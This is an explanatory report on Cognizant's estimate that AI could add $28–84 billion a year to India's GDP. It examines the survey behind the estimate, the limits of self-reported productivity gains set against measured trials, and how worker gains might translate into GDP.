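# Cognizant's estimate that AI could add up to $84 billion a year to India's GDP

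## What the study is and who published it

In early November 2026 Cognizant, an American technology services company with most of its staff in India, published an estimate of how much artificial intelligence (AI) could add to India's gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Cognizant calculated that India's GDP could be $28 billion to $84 billion a year higher if businesses adopt AI to a realistic extent. The company also gave a figure of $830 billion a year, about ten times the top of that range, for the case in which the whole workforce adopts AI and every gain in productivity becomes economic output. Cognizant called this figure a theoretical upper limit and said it is not a forecast.

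The estimate is based on a survey in which 97% of employees in India reported that AI had made them more productive, by 15% on average. The fullest public account is Dhruvaraj's *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India's GDP* (2026), published in The New Indian Express on 3 November. Two days later, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *जीडीपी को 84 अरब डॉलर तक बढ़ा सकता है एआई* (2026) reported the same range of estimates and survey results, and credited them to Cognizant India, the company's Indian arm.

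Cognizant does not appear to have published the full study, so its title, the survey dates, how Cognizant chose the respondents and the formula behind the dollar figures are unknown. The formula matters most because employees can report how much faster they work but not how that affects GDP, so Cognizant had to convert their answers into a GDP figure.

### The people in the survey

Cognizant surveyed 700 employees of large companies and 75 senior executives. They came from 10 industries, which Dhruvaraj says include healthcare, communications, technology, banking, retail and consumer goods, and manufacturing. The employees described their own work and training, while the executives answered questions about their companies, such as costs, revenue and how many staff have AI tools.

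The samples of 700 employees and 75 executives are small to divide among ten industries. If Cognizant had drawn its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50% would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of people asked. That is about 4 percentage points either way for the employees, which is reasonable, but about 11 points for the executives. An even split across the industries would leave 70 employees in each, with a margin of about 12 points, so a gap of a few points between two industries could easily be chance.

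It is also generous to assume that Cognizant sampled the 700 employees at random. Cognizant did publish its method for a different study this year, *37% of Entry Level Tasks in India Already Done by AI* (2026). For that study, Cognizant and the education company Pearson commissioned Wakefield Research, a market research firm, to survey 750 human resources professionals in the US, the UK and India. All were directors or above at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and they were invited by email and answered online between 23 March and 3 April. These details let readers see who could have been asked. If Cognizant recruited the 700 employees in a similar way, those who replied may be keener on AI than their colleagues, and a margin of error doesn't account for that.

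The other difficulty is that large companies employ only a small part of India's workforce, so a bigger sample of the same kind of people would not help. Most Indians work informally, without a formal contract or social security. The "entire workforce" of the $830 billion case includes both a software tester at a bank and a farm labourer, but only the tester resembles the people Cognizant asked.

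### A possible link to Cognizant's global surveys

The Indian respondents appear to be part of a larger survey. Dhruvaraj reports that 74% of the Indian employees had completed AI training, compared with 56% globally, so Cognizant must have had figures from other countries. It ran at least two big surveys that could have supplied them.

The likelier candidate is the survey behind Cognizant's *No skills, no payoff* (2026), published in June. It covered 1,100 senior business leaders and 4,400 employees, also in 10 industries, at 100 startups and at companies in the Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest listed companies. A companion piece, Cognizant's *Closing the AI execution gap* (2026), draws on the same leaders. Cognizant asked the leaders about worker productivity, costs, revenue and abandoned AI projects, and the Indian executives gave answers on the same topics. If the Indian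 respondents were part of this group, they would make up about 16% of its employees and 7% of its leaders, which is plausible. But neither publication lists the countries surveyed or mentions India.

The second candidate fits less well. Cognizant's *New frontiers, new frictions* describes a survey of more than 10,000 workers, in "more than 20 key geographies" according to its introduction but 10 according to its chart notes. It sorts workers into seven types by their attitude to AI and has no separate group of executives. It also contains a 56% figure, but this is the share of trained workers in the most reluctant group who thought their training was effective, not the share of people who finished training.

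So the link is unconfirmed in both cases. It is worth confirming because over 90% of the organisations in the June survey have annual revenues above $1 billion, and the average is roughly $7.6 billion. If the 700 Indian employees came from companies like these, they are even less typical of Indian workers than the phrase "enterprise employee" suggests.

### GDP, productivity and growth

The definition of GDP includes the word "final" to prevent double counting. When a bakery buys flour and sells bread, only the bread counts, because its price already covers the flour. Company revenue has no such safeguard, so revenue and GDP are easy to confuse and risky to compare.

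*Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a report from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, says that the technology services industry contributes nearly 7% of GDP and earns around $265 billion a year. That revenue is 6.6% of India's GDP of roughly $4 trillion, so the 7% appears to be revenue divided by GDP. If so, it overstates the industry's share of what India produces, because part of the revenue pays for things the industry bought from others.

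Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour worked. Something like 600 million people work in India, so each produces around $6,700 a year on average. Both totals are round numbers. The dollar value of GDP moves with the exchange rate, and the count of workers depends on how statisticians treat people such as unpaid helpers on family farms. They are good enough to give Cognizant's figures a scale:

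| Cognizant's figure | Share of India's GDP | Per worker, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $28 billion | 0.7% | $47 |
| $84 billion | 2.1% | $140 |
| $830 billion | about 21% | about $1,380 |

The last column divides the money among all workers, including the many who would not use AI in the realistic scenarios. Those who did use it would have to account for much more than $140 each.

All three figures describe a higher level of GDP, not a faster rate of growth. Cognizant means that each year's GDP would be higher by the stated amount than it would have been without AI. The phrase "could add $84 billion annually" is easy to misread as a further $84 billion on top of the last every year. That reading can't be right, because adding a further $830 billion each year would double a $4 trillion economy in five years.

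If AI adds a constant $84 billion a year to GDP, the economy stays $84 billion larger than it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate rises only in the first year. Suppose a $4 trillion economy grows by 8% a year without AI. After one year it would reach $4.32 trillion. With the extra $84 billion it reaches $4.404 trillion, which is growth of 10.1%. In the second year AI still contributes $84 billion and GDP reaches about $4.75 trillion, but growth falls to 7.8%.

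Companies would adopt AI gradually, and Dhruvaraj gives no year by which India would reach any of these levels. If India took ten years to reach the full $84 billion a year, annual growth would rise by at most about a fifth of a percentage point.

The effect of a lasting change in the growth rate, by contrast, compounds over time. If the same economy grew by 8.5% a year instead of 8%, it would be only $20 billion larger in the first year. The difference would pass $84 billion in the fourth year and $400 billion in the tenth, and it would keep growing.

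NITI Aayog has written that India needs to grow by 8% a year to achieve "Viksit Bharat", the government's goal of a developed India, and that AI can be "the decisive lever" for raising productivity. Cognizant's realistic range only modestly supports that view. At 8% growth, India's economy would add $320 billion in the first year, nearly four times the top of the range, and would have to add more the next year.

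### What Cognizant sells

Cognizant builds and runs computer systems for other companies. It provides consulting and outsourcing to some of the world's largest enterprises, in fields such as finance, healthcare and media, according to *Cognizant Technology Solutions Corp*, a profile by the investment research firm Morningstar. Its headquarters are in Teaneck, New Jersey, but roughly 70% of its nearly 350,000 employees, about 240,000 people, are in India. Cognizant (2026) reported revenue of $21.1 billion for 2025.

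AI is a growing part of what Cognizant offers. The company now calls itself an "AI Builder", meaning that it designs and builds AI systems to fit each client. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) covers the company's investor call in late October, days before the Indian study came out. On the call, chief executive Ravi Kumar S reported more than 8,500 AI engagements and called agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the biggest opportunity in the corporate market since digitization. About 315,000 Cognizant employees use the company's AI training platform, SkillSpring, which it has also begun offering to clients.

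Cognizant attaches conditions to its estimate, including the use of two things it sells, AI tools and training. Rajesh Varrier, who chairs Cognizant India, told the press that realizing the potential will require "adoption of AI tools across enterprises, continued investment in skilling" and a favourable environment for responsible AI.

The company's other research this year follows a similar line. In March, Cognizant (2026) announced that its study of 600 AI decision makers found that companies overwhelmingly prefer IT services firms, including "AI Builder" firms, to help them get value from AI. In June, Cognizant (2026) estimated the untapped value of AI across the Global 2000 at $4.7 trillion a year. It found that two-thirds of business leaders could not yet show measurable gains in business productivity, and that the better performers were more likely to hire outside partners. Kumar called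 the shortfall an "execution gap" and said that "Cognizant exists precisely to close it." Cognizant's *Only 12% of Indian Enterprises Have a Fully Consolidated View* (2026), published in July, covers Indian companies that lack a complete picture of their technology spending.

None of this makes the Indian figures wrong. Cognizant said openly that the $830 billion is not a forecast, and it published survey answers from executives that are unflattering to AI. But those answers hurt Cognizant less than they would hurt a company that only sells AI software. Cognizant tells clients that AI is worth a great deal and that most companies have not yet managed to capture that value, so both the large potential and the poor record so far help it sell.

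The publisher's commercial interest matters more for the dollar figures than for the survey counts. The publisher has fairly little room to influence the counts beyond wording the questions and choosing whom to ask. The dollar figures depend much more on judgment, because someone had to decide how much adoption counts as "realistic" and how much of a worker's gain becomes output. Modest changes in either assumption would move the result by tens of billions of dollars.

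## What the reported 15% productivity gain measures

The 15% is an average of workers' own estimates of how much more productive AI has made them, not a measured change in output. Such estimates are hard to make because workers have to guess how much they would have done without AI. Neither news account of the Indian study mentions anyone timing the employees or counting what they produced.

"Productive" can also mean several things. An employee who answers "15%" may mean that a task takes less time, that they get more done in an hour, that their work is better, or that the company produces more because of them. Only extra company output bears directly on GDP, and of the four it is the hardest for an individual employee to see.

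### From a faster report to more output

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports on claims, and AI cuts the time for each report by 15%. A report that took 60 minutes now takes 51, so the clerk's output per hour of report writing rises by 17.6% (60 / 51 = 1.176). But the clerk saves only an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of their working time. The clerk could honestly answer 15%, 18% or 4% if asked how much more productive AI has made them.

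So far the insurer has not produced anything more. To do so, it needs the clerk to spend the spare hour and a half on other work worth doing. If the number of claims is fixed, the insurer gets the same reports slightly earlier. A manager who checks every report also has to keep up. If the manager was already busy, extra reports will sit in a queue, and if the AI's drafts contain more mistakes, each one will take longer to check. The insurer could also benefit by employing fewer clerks, though someone would have to decide to do that. It could also settle claims more accurately, but that benefit might never appear in the clerk's answer.

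Software companies have already run into the checking problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing their code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer on one of these teams could truthfully report a gain even if the team as a whole gained little.

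Gains in speed can also exceed gains in value because people change what they work on. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about both. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026).

METR illustrates the gap with an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the academic has done 36 + 120 = 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But without AI the academic would probably not have built a website, and may not have needed one.

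Cognizant's wording is unknown, so the Indian employees may have been thinking of speed. METR's impression is that people commonly do.

### The Indian answers and the global ones

In Cognizant's global survey of 4,400 employees, published in June, 90% felt that AI had raised their productivity by more than 5%. Almost half (46%) put the gain at 10%, and 17% put it above 20%. Cognizant calls these gains "perceived" throughout. The Indian results look a little better, with 97% reporting a gain and an average of 15%.

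The two surveys may have asked different questions, though. The global 90% leaves out anyone who gained less than 5%, while the Indian 97% may include people who noticed any improvement. If another 7% of the global employees had gained 2% or 3%, the two figures would match.

The average is harder to compare because Cognizant gives no global average for employees. A rough estimate is about 13%, assuming that the 46% gained 10%, the 17% gained 25%, the other 27% of employees above the 5% line gained 15%, and everyone else gained nothing. If the 17% gained 40% instead, the average rises to more than 15%. The Indian average is therefore close to what the global answers would give, and it may depend heavily on a small number of people with very large gains.

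The 15% figure may also depend on how Cognizant turned answers into numbers. Its survey of more than 10,000 workers sorted gains into bands of 0–10%, 10–20% and more than 20%. If Cognizant did the same in India, it had to choose a value for each band, such as 5%, 15% and 25%. With those values, an average of 15% could mean that all employees were in the middle band, or that half were in the bottom band and half in the top. The value for the top band would be a guess, because that band has no upper limit.

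In Cognizant's June study, business leaders' average figures for worker productivity gains ranged from about 11% to 17%, depending on the state of a company's technology and what it invested in. These averages combine gains the leaders had already seen with gains they anticipated. In a note to its chart, Cognizant says the figures "reflect perception of improvement rather than independently verified figures." If the Indian 15% also includes anticipated gains, it overstates what AI had done for these employees by the time they answered.

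### What the industry percentages count

Dhruvaraj also reports results by industry, which are inconsistent with the 97% figure. Healthcare had "the highest share of employees reporting productivity gains", at 38%, followed by communications at 31%, technology and banking at 28% each, and retail and consumer goods at 18%. If no industry was above 38%, the share for all employees could not be either. In the next sentence, Dhruvaraj writes that 82% of employees in manufacturing reported some improvement, more than double the share given as the highest.

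The 82% and the 97% are compatible. If manufacturing supplied a tenth of the employees, the other nine industries would have to average just under 99%. So the lower percentages probably measure something else.

The five figures are very unlikely to be the average productivity gain in each industry. They average 28.6%, so if all ten industries were the same size and the overall average was 15%, the other five, including manufacturing, would have to average 1.4%.

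The industry figures are more likely to be the shares of employees with large gains. Dhruvaraj reports that 27% of manufacturing employees "expected gains of more than 20%", and 27% would fall between the figures for banking and retail. If the other figures use the same cut-off, 38% of healthcare employees gained, or expected to gain, more than 20%. The Indian shares would then be well above the 17% in the global survey, which is possible, since more of the Indian employees have had AI training. But this is an inference from one sentence about one industry. Cognizant has not published the question, and it is unclear from "expected" whether these employees had seen such gains yet.

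Cognizant has published a confusing percentage like this before. Its June report on training describes a gap between "trained (64%) and untrained workers (36%)" in reporting gains of 20% or more. The chart title shows that 64% of the workers with such gains had received training, not that 64% of trained workers had such gains.

Until Cognizant releases its survey questions, the industry figures are a poor guide to where AI helps most. They do not show that AI failed to help 62% of healthcare employees.

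### Sampling error and selection

Sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the whole group, is smaller for percentages near 100% than for those near 50%. The margin of error depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who gave the answer, and this product is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. For 97% of 700 employees, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points. The margin on the 15% average gain would also be small, at less than 1 point, if employees' answers typically lay about 10 points from the average.

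The industry figures are less precise because each is based on only 70 employees. Healthcare's 38% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 49%. Its 7-point lead over communications could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two groups of this size is about 16 points. The 20-point gap between healthcare and retail is more convincing, although comparing the highest and lowest of several groups tends to exaggerate the difference.

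If Cognizant did not draw its employees at random, selection could distort the result much more than chance. For example, if half of a company's staff gain 20% from AI and half gain 5%, the true average is 12.5%. But if the people with the larger gain are three times as likely to answer a survey about AI, the survey average will be 16.25%. Surveying ten times as many people would still overstate the gain, because the result would only get closer to 16.25%.

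Another Indian survey shows how much the choice of respondents and questions can matter. In the consulting firm EY's *India leads globally on ‘AI Advantage’ at work* (2025), 86% of the 800 employees surveyed in India said that AI has a positive effect on productivity, 11 points below Cognizant's 97%. With samples of this size, chance would explain only 2 or 3 points of the gap. EY published its results almost a year earlier, so opinions may have changed since. EY also asked about AI's effect in general, and only around 62% of its Indian respondents regularly used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at work.

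Cognizant's 97%, by contrast, refers to improvements "after using AI", so it may cover only people who use it. One strong sign of this is that executives in the same study estimated that only 36% of employees had access to AI tools. If that is roughly right, 97% of a random sample of employees could not have reported a gain unless a great many of them were using tools their employers had not provided. It seems more likely that Cognizant mostly reached people who already had AI. The 97% is believable for them, but we can learn little from it about their colleagues.

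### Developers who felt faster

Even a perfectly selected group can misjudge its own productivity gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known evidence, a randomised trial in which METR measured developers' work and also asked them how they thought AI had affected it. The 16 developers contributed to large, well-established software projects and had worked on their project for five years on average.

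Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average completion time too large to be luck is evidence that AI caused it. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

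The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Measured as output per hour, they thought they had gained 25% but had lost about 16%. If they had reported that 25% gain in Cognizant's survey, they would have raised its average.

Outsiders did no better. Economists predicted a 39% cut in time, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

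The developers recorded their own hours, so the trial also relied on self-reports. But recording how long a finished task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken in other circumstances. The researchers could also check the developers' behaviour against screen recordings, and they labelled 143 hours of these in detail.

The size of the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects work in Indian offices. The trial covered 16 experts using early-2025 AI models on code they knew extremely well, in projects with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings. It would also be wrong to correct Cognizant's figure by subtracting the roughly 40-point gap between what the experts believed and what the trial measured, which would turn a 15% gain into a 25% loss. But the trial does show that skilled people can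 be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even immediately after doing the work.

From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. The 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

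METR thinks the real gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the rules. People using AI agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often did something else while the agent worked.

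Selection therefore lowered the gain METR measured, whereas it typically raises a survey's average. People who love AI are more likely to answer questions about it but less likely to join an experiment that takes it away.

### Measured gains in other jobs

The closest measured match for Cognizant's 15% comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. The company did not assign the assistant at random, so the economists compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most and also did better work, while the best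 agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because the resolved issues were counted from the company's records. It also suggests that the Indian figure is not absurd. But answering customers is most of a support agent's job, and another customer is usually waiting, so nearly all the time saved goes into resolving more issues. The insurance clerk spends only a quarter of the week writing reports. A 15% gain across the clerk's whole job would require a much larger gain on the reports, or help with many other tasks.

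The agents also seem to have learned something from the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill development, notes that when the assistant was down, they still handled chats faster than they had before using it.

In other experiments, the effects vary greatly with the task. Developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a programming task 55.8% faster than a group without it. The task was to write a very basic web server that passed automatic tests, which is much more clearly defined than most programming. In another experiment, management consultants who used the AI model GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer, though they might well have reported saving time.

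*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) reports a newer trial, run outside companies. The trial gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a realistic business problem and paid them according to how well they did. Some had an AI assistant. AI improved performance for everyone, and people with less education gained substantially more. Participants then did another exercise without AI, and the paper concludes that differences in underlying skills still affected how well people worked alone and how effectively they used the tool.

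If the same pattern holds in Indian companies, the average gain will depend on who is in the sample. The large-company employees in Cognizant's sample are probably better educated than most Indian workers, so less educated people using the same tools on a similar office task might gain more than they did. But most Indian workers do not do such office tasks, so the trial does not show how much the whole workforce would gain.

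Measuring productivity gains avoids the problem of imagining a world without AI, but studies don't all measure the same thing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) includes 14 studies of programmers. Nine measured how long tasks took, four counted commits, which are saved batches of changes to code, and one counted lines of code. AI can increase commits and lines of code without anyone getting more useful work done, because developers may save their work in smaller pieces and AI may write longer code for the same function.

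### Why self-reports are still worth having

No experiment covers ten Indian industries. A trial typically takes months, costs a lot and studies one task or occupation, whereas researchers can use a survey to quickly ask people about all their work. Employees also know things that records of completed tasks don't show, such as whether a document was worth writing or whether AI spared them a job they would otherwise have put off. METR still runs surveys and recommends them as a complement to other evidence, even though its own trial did much to discredit self-reports.

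In its 2026 survey, METR asked about the value of people's work in several ways. The answers were moderately consistent, and METR discarded only 3% of respondents for contradictory or impossible answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR looked closely at seven people who reported on two or more questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by at least 10. It could see the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

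METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they adjusted their estimates because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect in the earlier trial. The employees in Cognizant's survey probably didn't have that reason to be cautious.

Self-reports can also be useful for tracking change. If people overestimate by about the same amount each year, a rise in their answers still reflects a real rise. Cognizant could learn more by surveying the same 700 employees again in a year than by surveying 7,000 new ones now. METR wants to resurvey its own participants, and also suggests asking managers about the value their staff produce. Cognizant did ask executives, and only 35% reported improvements in workforce productivity, a much less positive view than the employees gave.

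The 15% figure could also be too low, because AI is improving quickly and a survey describes the tools people had when they answered it. Looking back, respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. They put the multiple at 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. These are self-reports from technical workers who use AI heavily, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, so the levels may be far too high. But the upward trend matches METR's trials, in which the estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a likely speed-up within a year.

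Studies that measure productivity go out of date even faster than surveys, because they take longer to run and publish. The assistant that the support agents used came out before ChatGPT, and the developers in the first METR trial could use AI agents, but only those of early 2025. A low gain measured in 2025 is therefore weak evidence against a higher gain reported in late 2026.

If the Indian employees answered Cognizant's survey in the spring, many of them would have had better tools by the time the study came out in November, and would have better ones still by the time India reached the adoption levels in Cognizant's realistic scenarios. A 15% gain is plausible for today's users on work that AI does well, but it is probably too high across all their work. It could easily be too low for users a few years from now.

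## How a worker's gain becomes a figure for GDP

Cognizant has not published its formula, but any estimate of this kind has to settle how much the workers produce, how much more productive AI makes the ones who use it, how many use it, and how much of their gain turns into extra output. The general calculation multiplies the four:

added GDP = output of the workers covered × average gain × adoption × conversion

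Suppose an insurer's 1,000 employees produce $20 million a year, net of what the insurer buys from other companies. If 40% of them use AI, each user becomes 15% more productive, and half of that gain becomes extra output, the insurer adds another $20 million × 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = $600,000 a year to GDP. That is a 3% increase, a fifth of the 15% gain its AI users would report in a survey.

### The four factors

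The output of the workers covered is the part of GDP they produce. Cognizant's $830 billion ceiling covers the entire workforce, so its starting point should be all of GDP. Other estimates start from a smaller group. EY's *The AIdea of India 2025* put the number of employees affected by AI at 38 million, and gave a productivity gain of 2.61% by 2030 for the organised sector only, roughly the part of the economy with formal jobs. Those 38 million are about 6% of India's workers. If each produced the national average of $6,700 a year, a 15% gain for all of them would be worth $38 billion. If they produced three times the average, as people in banks and software companies plausibly do, the gain would be worth about $115 billion.

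The average gain used in the GDP calculation is presumably the 15% from the survey, since it would be odd for Cognizant to collect that number and then use another, but Dhruvaraj does not say so outright. The 15% is probably too high as an average across all the work those employees do.

Adoption is the share of workers who use AI at work. A headcount is slightly wrong for this calculation because workers differ in how much they produce. If 10% of workers use AI and they produce 30% of India's output, the formula should use 30%. It is unclear whether Cognizant used the share of workers or the share of output.

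Conversion is the share of workers' gains that ends up as additional economic output. If a clerk finishes the week's reports early and goes home, conversion is zero. Over a quarter of the workers in Cognizant's June survey thought AI would reduce their hours, which would add nothing to GDP. Boston Consulting Group found that 61% of Indian employees put the time they save into strategic tasks, according to Rediff's *How Indian Employees Are Leveraging AI To Save 15 Hours Weekly* (2026). However, that figure is a share of employees, and nobody has measured what the strategic tasks produced.

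Dhruvaraj reports that the economic gains depend on how widely businesses adopt AI and on whether employees' improvements become measurable output. Cognizant set both adoption and conversion to output at 100% to calculate the ceiling. The values it used in the realistic scenarios are unknown.

Cognizant's earlier US report, *New work, new world with generative AI*, is a rough guide to how the company builds scenarios. Cognizant and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics modelled low, central and high adoption. In the low case, AI raised annual US productivity by 1.7% and GDP by $477 billion by 2032. In the high case, it raised them by 3.5% and $1.043 trillion. Cognizant (2024) wrote that business adoption could rise from 13% to 31% in four to eight years. If the Indian scenarios use similar adoption rates, the rate at which workers' gains become GDP has to be low to produce the published figures.

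### Working back from the ceiling

The realistic range of $28 billion to $84 billion is 3.4% to 10.1% of $830 billion. If Cognizant used the same workforce and the same average gain each time, adoption multiplied by conversion must equal 3.4% in the low scenario and 10.1% in the high one.

Many combinations of adoption and conversion would leave 10% of the ceiling. For example, 30% adoption with one-third conversion would, since 0.3 × 0.333 ≈ 0.1. The table gives the conversion that each level of adoption would require. None of these pairs comes from Cognizant.

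| Adoption | Conversion needed for $28 billion | Conversion needed for $84 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | just over 100%, so impossible |
| 20% | 17% | 51% |
| 30% | 11% | 34% |
| 60% | 6% | 17% |
| 100% | 3% | 10% |

The top of the range is exactly three times the bottom. Holding conversion at one-third and raising adoption from 10% to 30% would give $28 billion and $83 billion, very close to Cognizant's range. Holding adoption at one-third and raising conversion from 10% to 30% would give the same results. The two versions would lead to different advice, because India would get the extra $56 billion either by giving AI to three times as many people or by having employers learn to make better use of the time that the same people save with the same tools.

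Thirty per cent of India's workforce is about 180 million people, nearly five times the 38 million employees in EY's analysis. If AI users produced three times the national average, 60 million of them would account for 30% of output. That number is much easier to imagine, but still large. On the same assumptions, the low scenario requires about 20 million AI users.

### Why the ceiling is not $600 billion

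A 15% gain for everyone, on a GDP of $4 trillion, comes to $600 billion. Cognizant's ceiling is $230 billion higher.

A mistake in the $4 trillion is unlikely to explain the gap. NITI Aayog's figures for the technology services industry imply a GDP of about $3.8 trillion. *The AI opportunity*, by the British research consultancy Public First, equates $250 billion with 7% of India's gross value added (GVA), which implies a GVA of about $3.6 trillion. GVA is GDP minus taxes on products plus subsidies on them, so it is usually a little smaller than GDP. These figures may describe earlier years, but using either would widen the gap.

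Cognizant may have used an average gain larger than 15%. The ceiling is 20.75% of $4 trillion, so a gain of about 21% would produce it. Part of the difference could come from treating the 15% as time saved, which for the insurance clerk meant 17.6% more output per hour. Applied to a GDP of $4 trillion, that gain would be $706 billion, which would account for a little under half of the difference.

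Alternatively, the ceiling may refer to a future year. A 15% gain is worth $830 billion when GDP is $5.5 trillion, which India would reach in a little over four years if its GDP in dollars grew by 8% a year. This seems the most likely single explanation, because Cognizant's American scenarios also looked years ahead. If it is right, the realistic figures are smaller relative to GDP than they look, since $84 billion would be 1.5% of that larger economy instead of 2.1%. But Dhruvaraj gives no target year, and a mixture of explanations would fit just as well. For example, a 17.6% gain in GDP after two years of growth comes to $823 billion.

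Cognizant might also have added several kinds of gain together, as it did in June for its $4.7 trillion estimate for the Global 2000. A Cognizant footnote gives enough detail to reconstruct most of that sum. The best-performing group of companies led the worst by 2.2 percentage points on revenue and 2.9 points on costs. Cognizant applied these gaps to $52 trillion of revenue and $48 trillion of costs, which gives $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion. It estimated labour costs at a quarter of revenue, or $13 trillion, so a 5.8-point gap in worker productivity would add about $0.75 trillion. That leaves roughly $1.4 trillion for business productivity. Cognizant acknowledged that the productivity gains partly overlap with the other two, and called the figures "indicative of scale rather than precise forecasts."

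If Cognizant had also valued the Indian workers' gains by their labour costs, the result would have been well below $600 billion, because wages are only part of GDP. If wages were half of GDP, a 15% gain would be worth $300 billion. Cognizant must therefore have used a different base or added something other than the workers' gains. Dhruvaraj's account mentions only productivity gains, which makes an addition less likely.

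Cognizant's estimate of up to $84 billion a year is not unusually large. *The Economic Impact of Generative AI* (2023), from the technology policy consultancy Access Partnership, estimated that generative AI could unlock $621 billion of "productive capacity" in India, close to a fifth of its 2021 GDP. "Capacity" is a useful word here because it means what people could produce, whether or not anyone would buy it.

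The missing $230 billion affects the realistic scenarios only if Cognizant calculated them as fractions of the ceiling. If it did, the same fractions of $600 billion would be about $20 billion to $61 billion a year.

Even $600 billion assumes that everything else workers need grows in line with their productivity. A hospital whose doctors work 15% faster still has the same number of beds. Economists often describe this with a production function, in which output depends on capital, such as buildings and machines, as well as labour. If capital and labour matter equally, output is proportional to √(capital × effective labour), where effective labour counts a worker who is 15% more productive as 1.15 workers. With capital fixed, output rises by √1.15 − 1, or 7.2%, which is about $290 billion. The rest of the $600 billion would come only as companies invest in more capital.

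### Starting from tasks instead of workers

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, took a different route in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu started from the tasks that AI can do and used this formula for the United States:

gain in total factor productivity = GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem. If, for example, the affected tasks account for 10% of GDP and AI lowers their cost by 15%, the country can do the same work with 1.5% less labour and capital overall. It can use what it saves to produce about 1.5% more, which in a $4 trillion economy would be $60 billion.

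Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, and that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments, including an early version of the customer support study, suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Allowing for some extra investment, Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by around 1%. A rise of that size in India's GDP would be about $40 billion, which is inside Cognizant's realistic range, although India's mix of work is very different from that of the US.

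The Indian services most exposed to AI are financial, IT and professional services. IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026) cites an Equirus Economics report that found they make up about 23% of India's GVA. If companies used AI for a quarter of the work in those services and saved 15% of its cost, the gain would be 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.86% of GVA. That is about $34 billion if GVA is close to $4 trillion. Using AI for half of the work would double the gain to $69 billion. The quarter, the half and the 15% are assumptions, but the calculation gives figures like Cognizant's without assuming that farm labourers gain as much as bank staff.

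Acemoglu's formula applies the clerk's 15% gain only to the quarter of the week spent on reports, but a calculation based on workers applies it to everything the clerk produces, unless the clerk had the whole job in mind when answering the survey.

Acemoglu's formula also has no separate conversion factor. It assumes that any labour and capital AI frees will be used elsewhere in the economy, so in effect it converts 100% of a much smaller gain. That assumption makes sense over ten years in a country with plenty of other jobs, but it is more optimistic for India, where people who lose an office job may end up doing informal work that produces far less.

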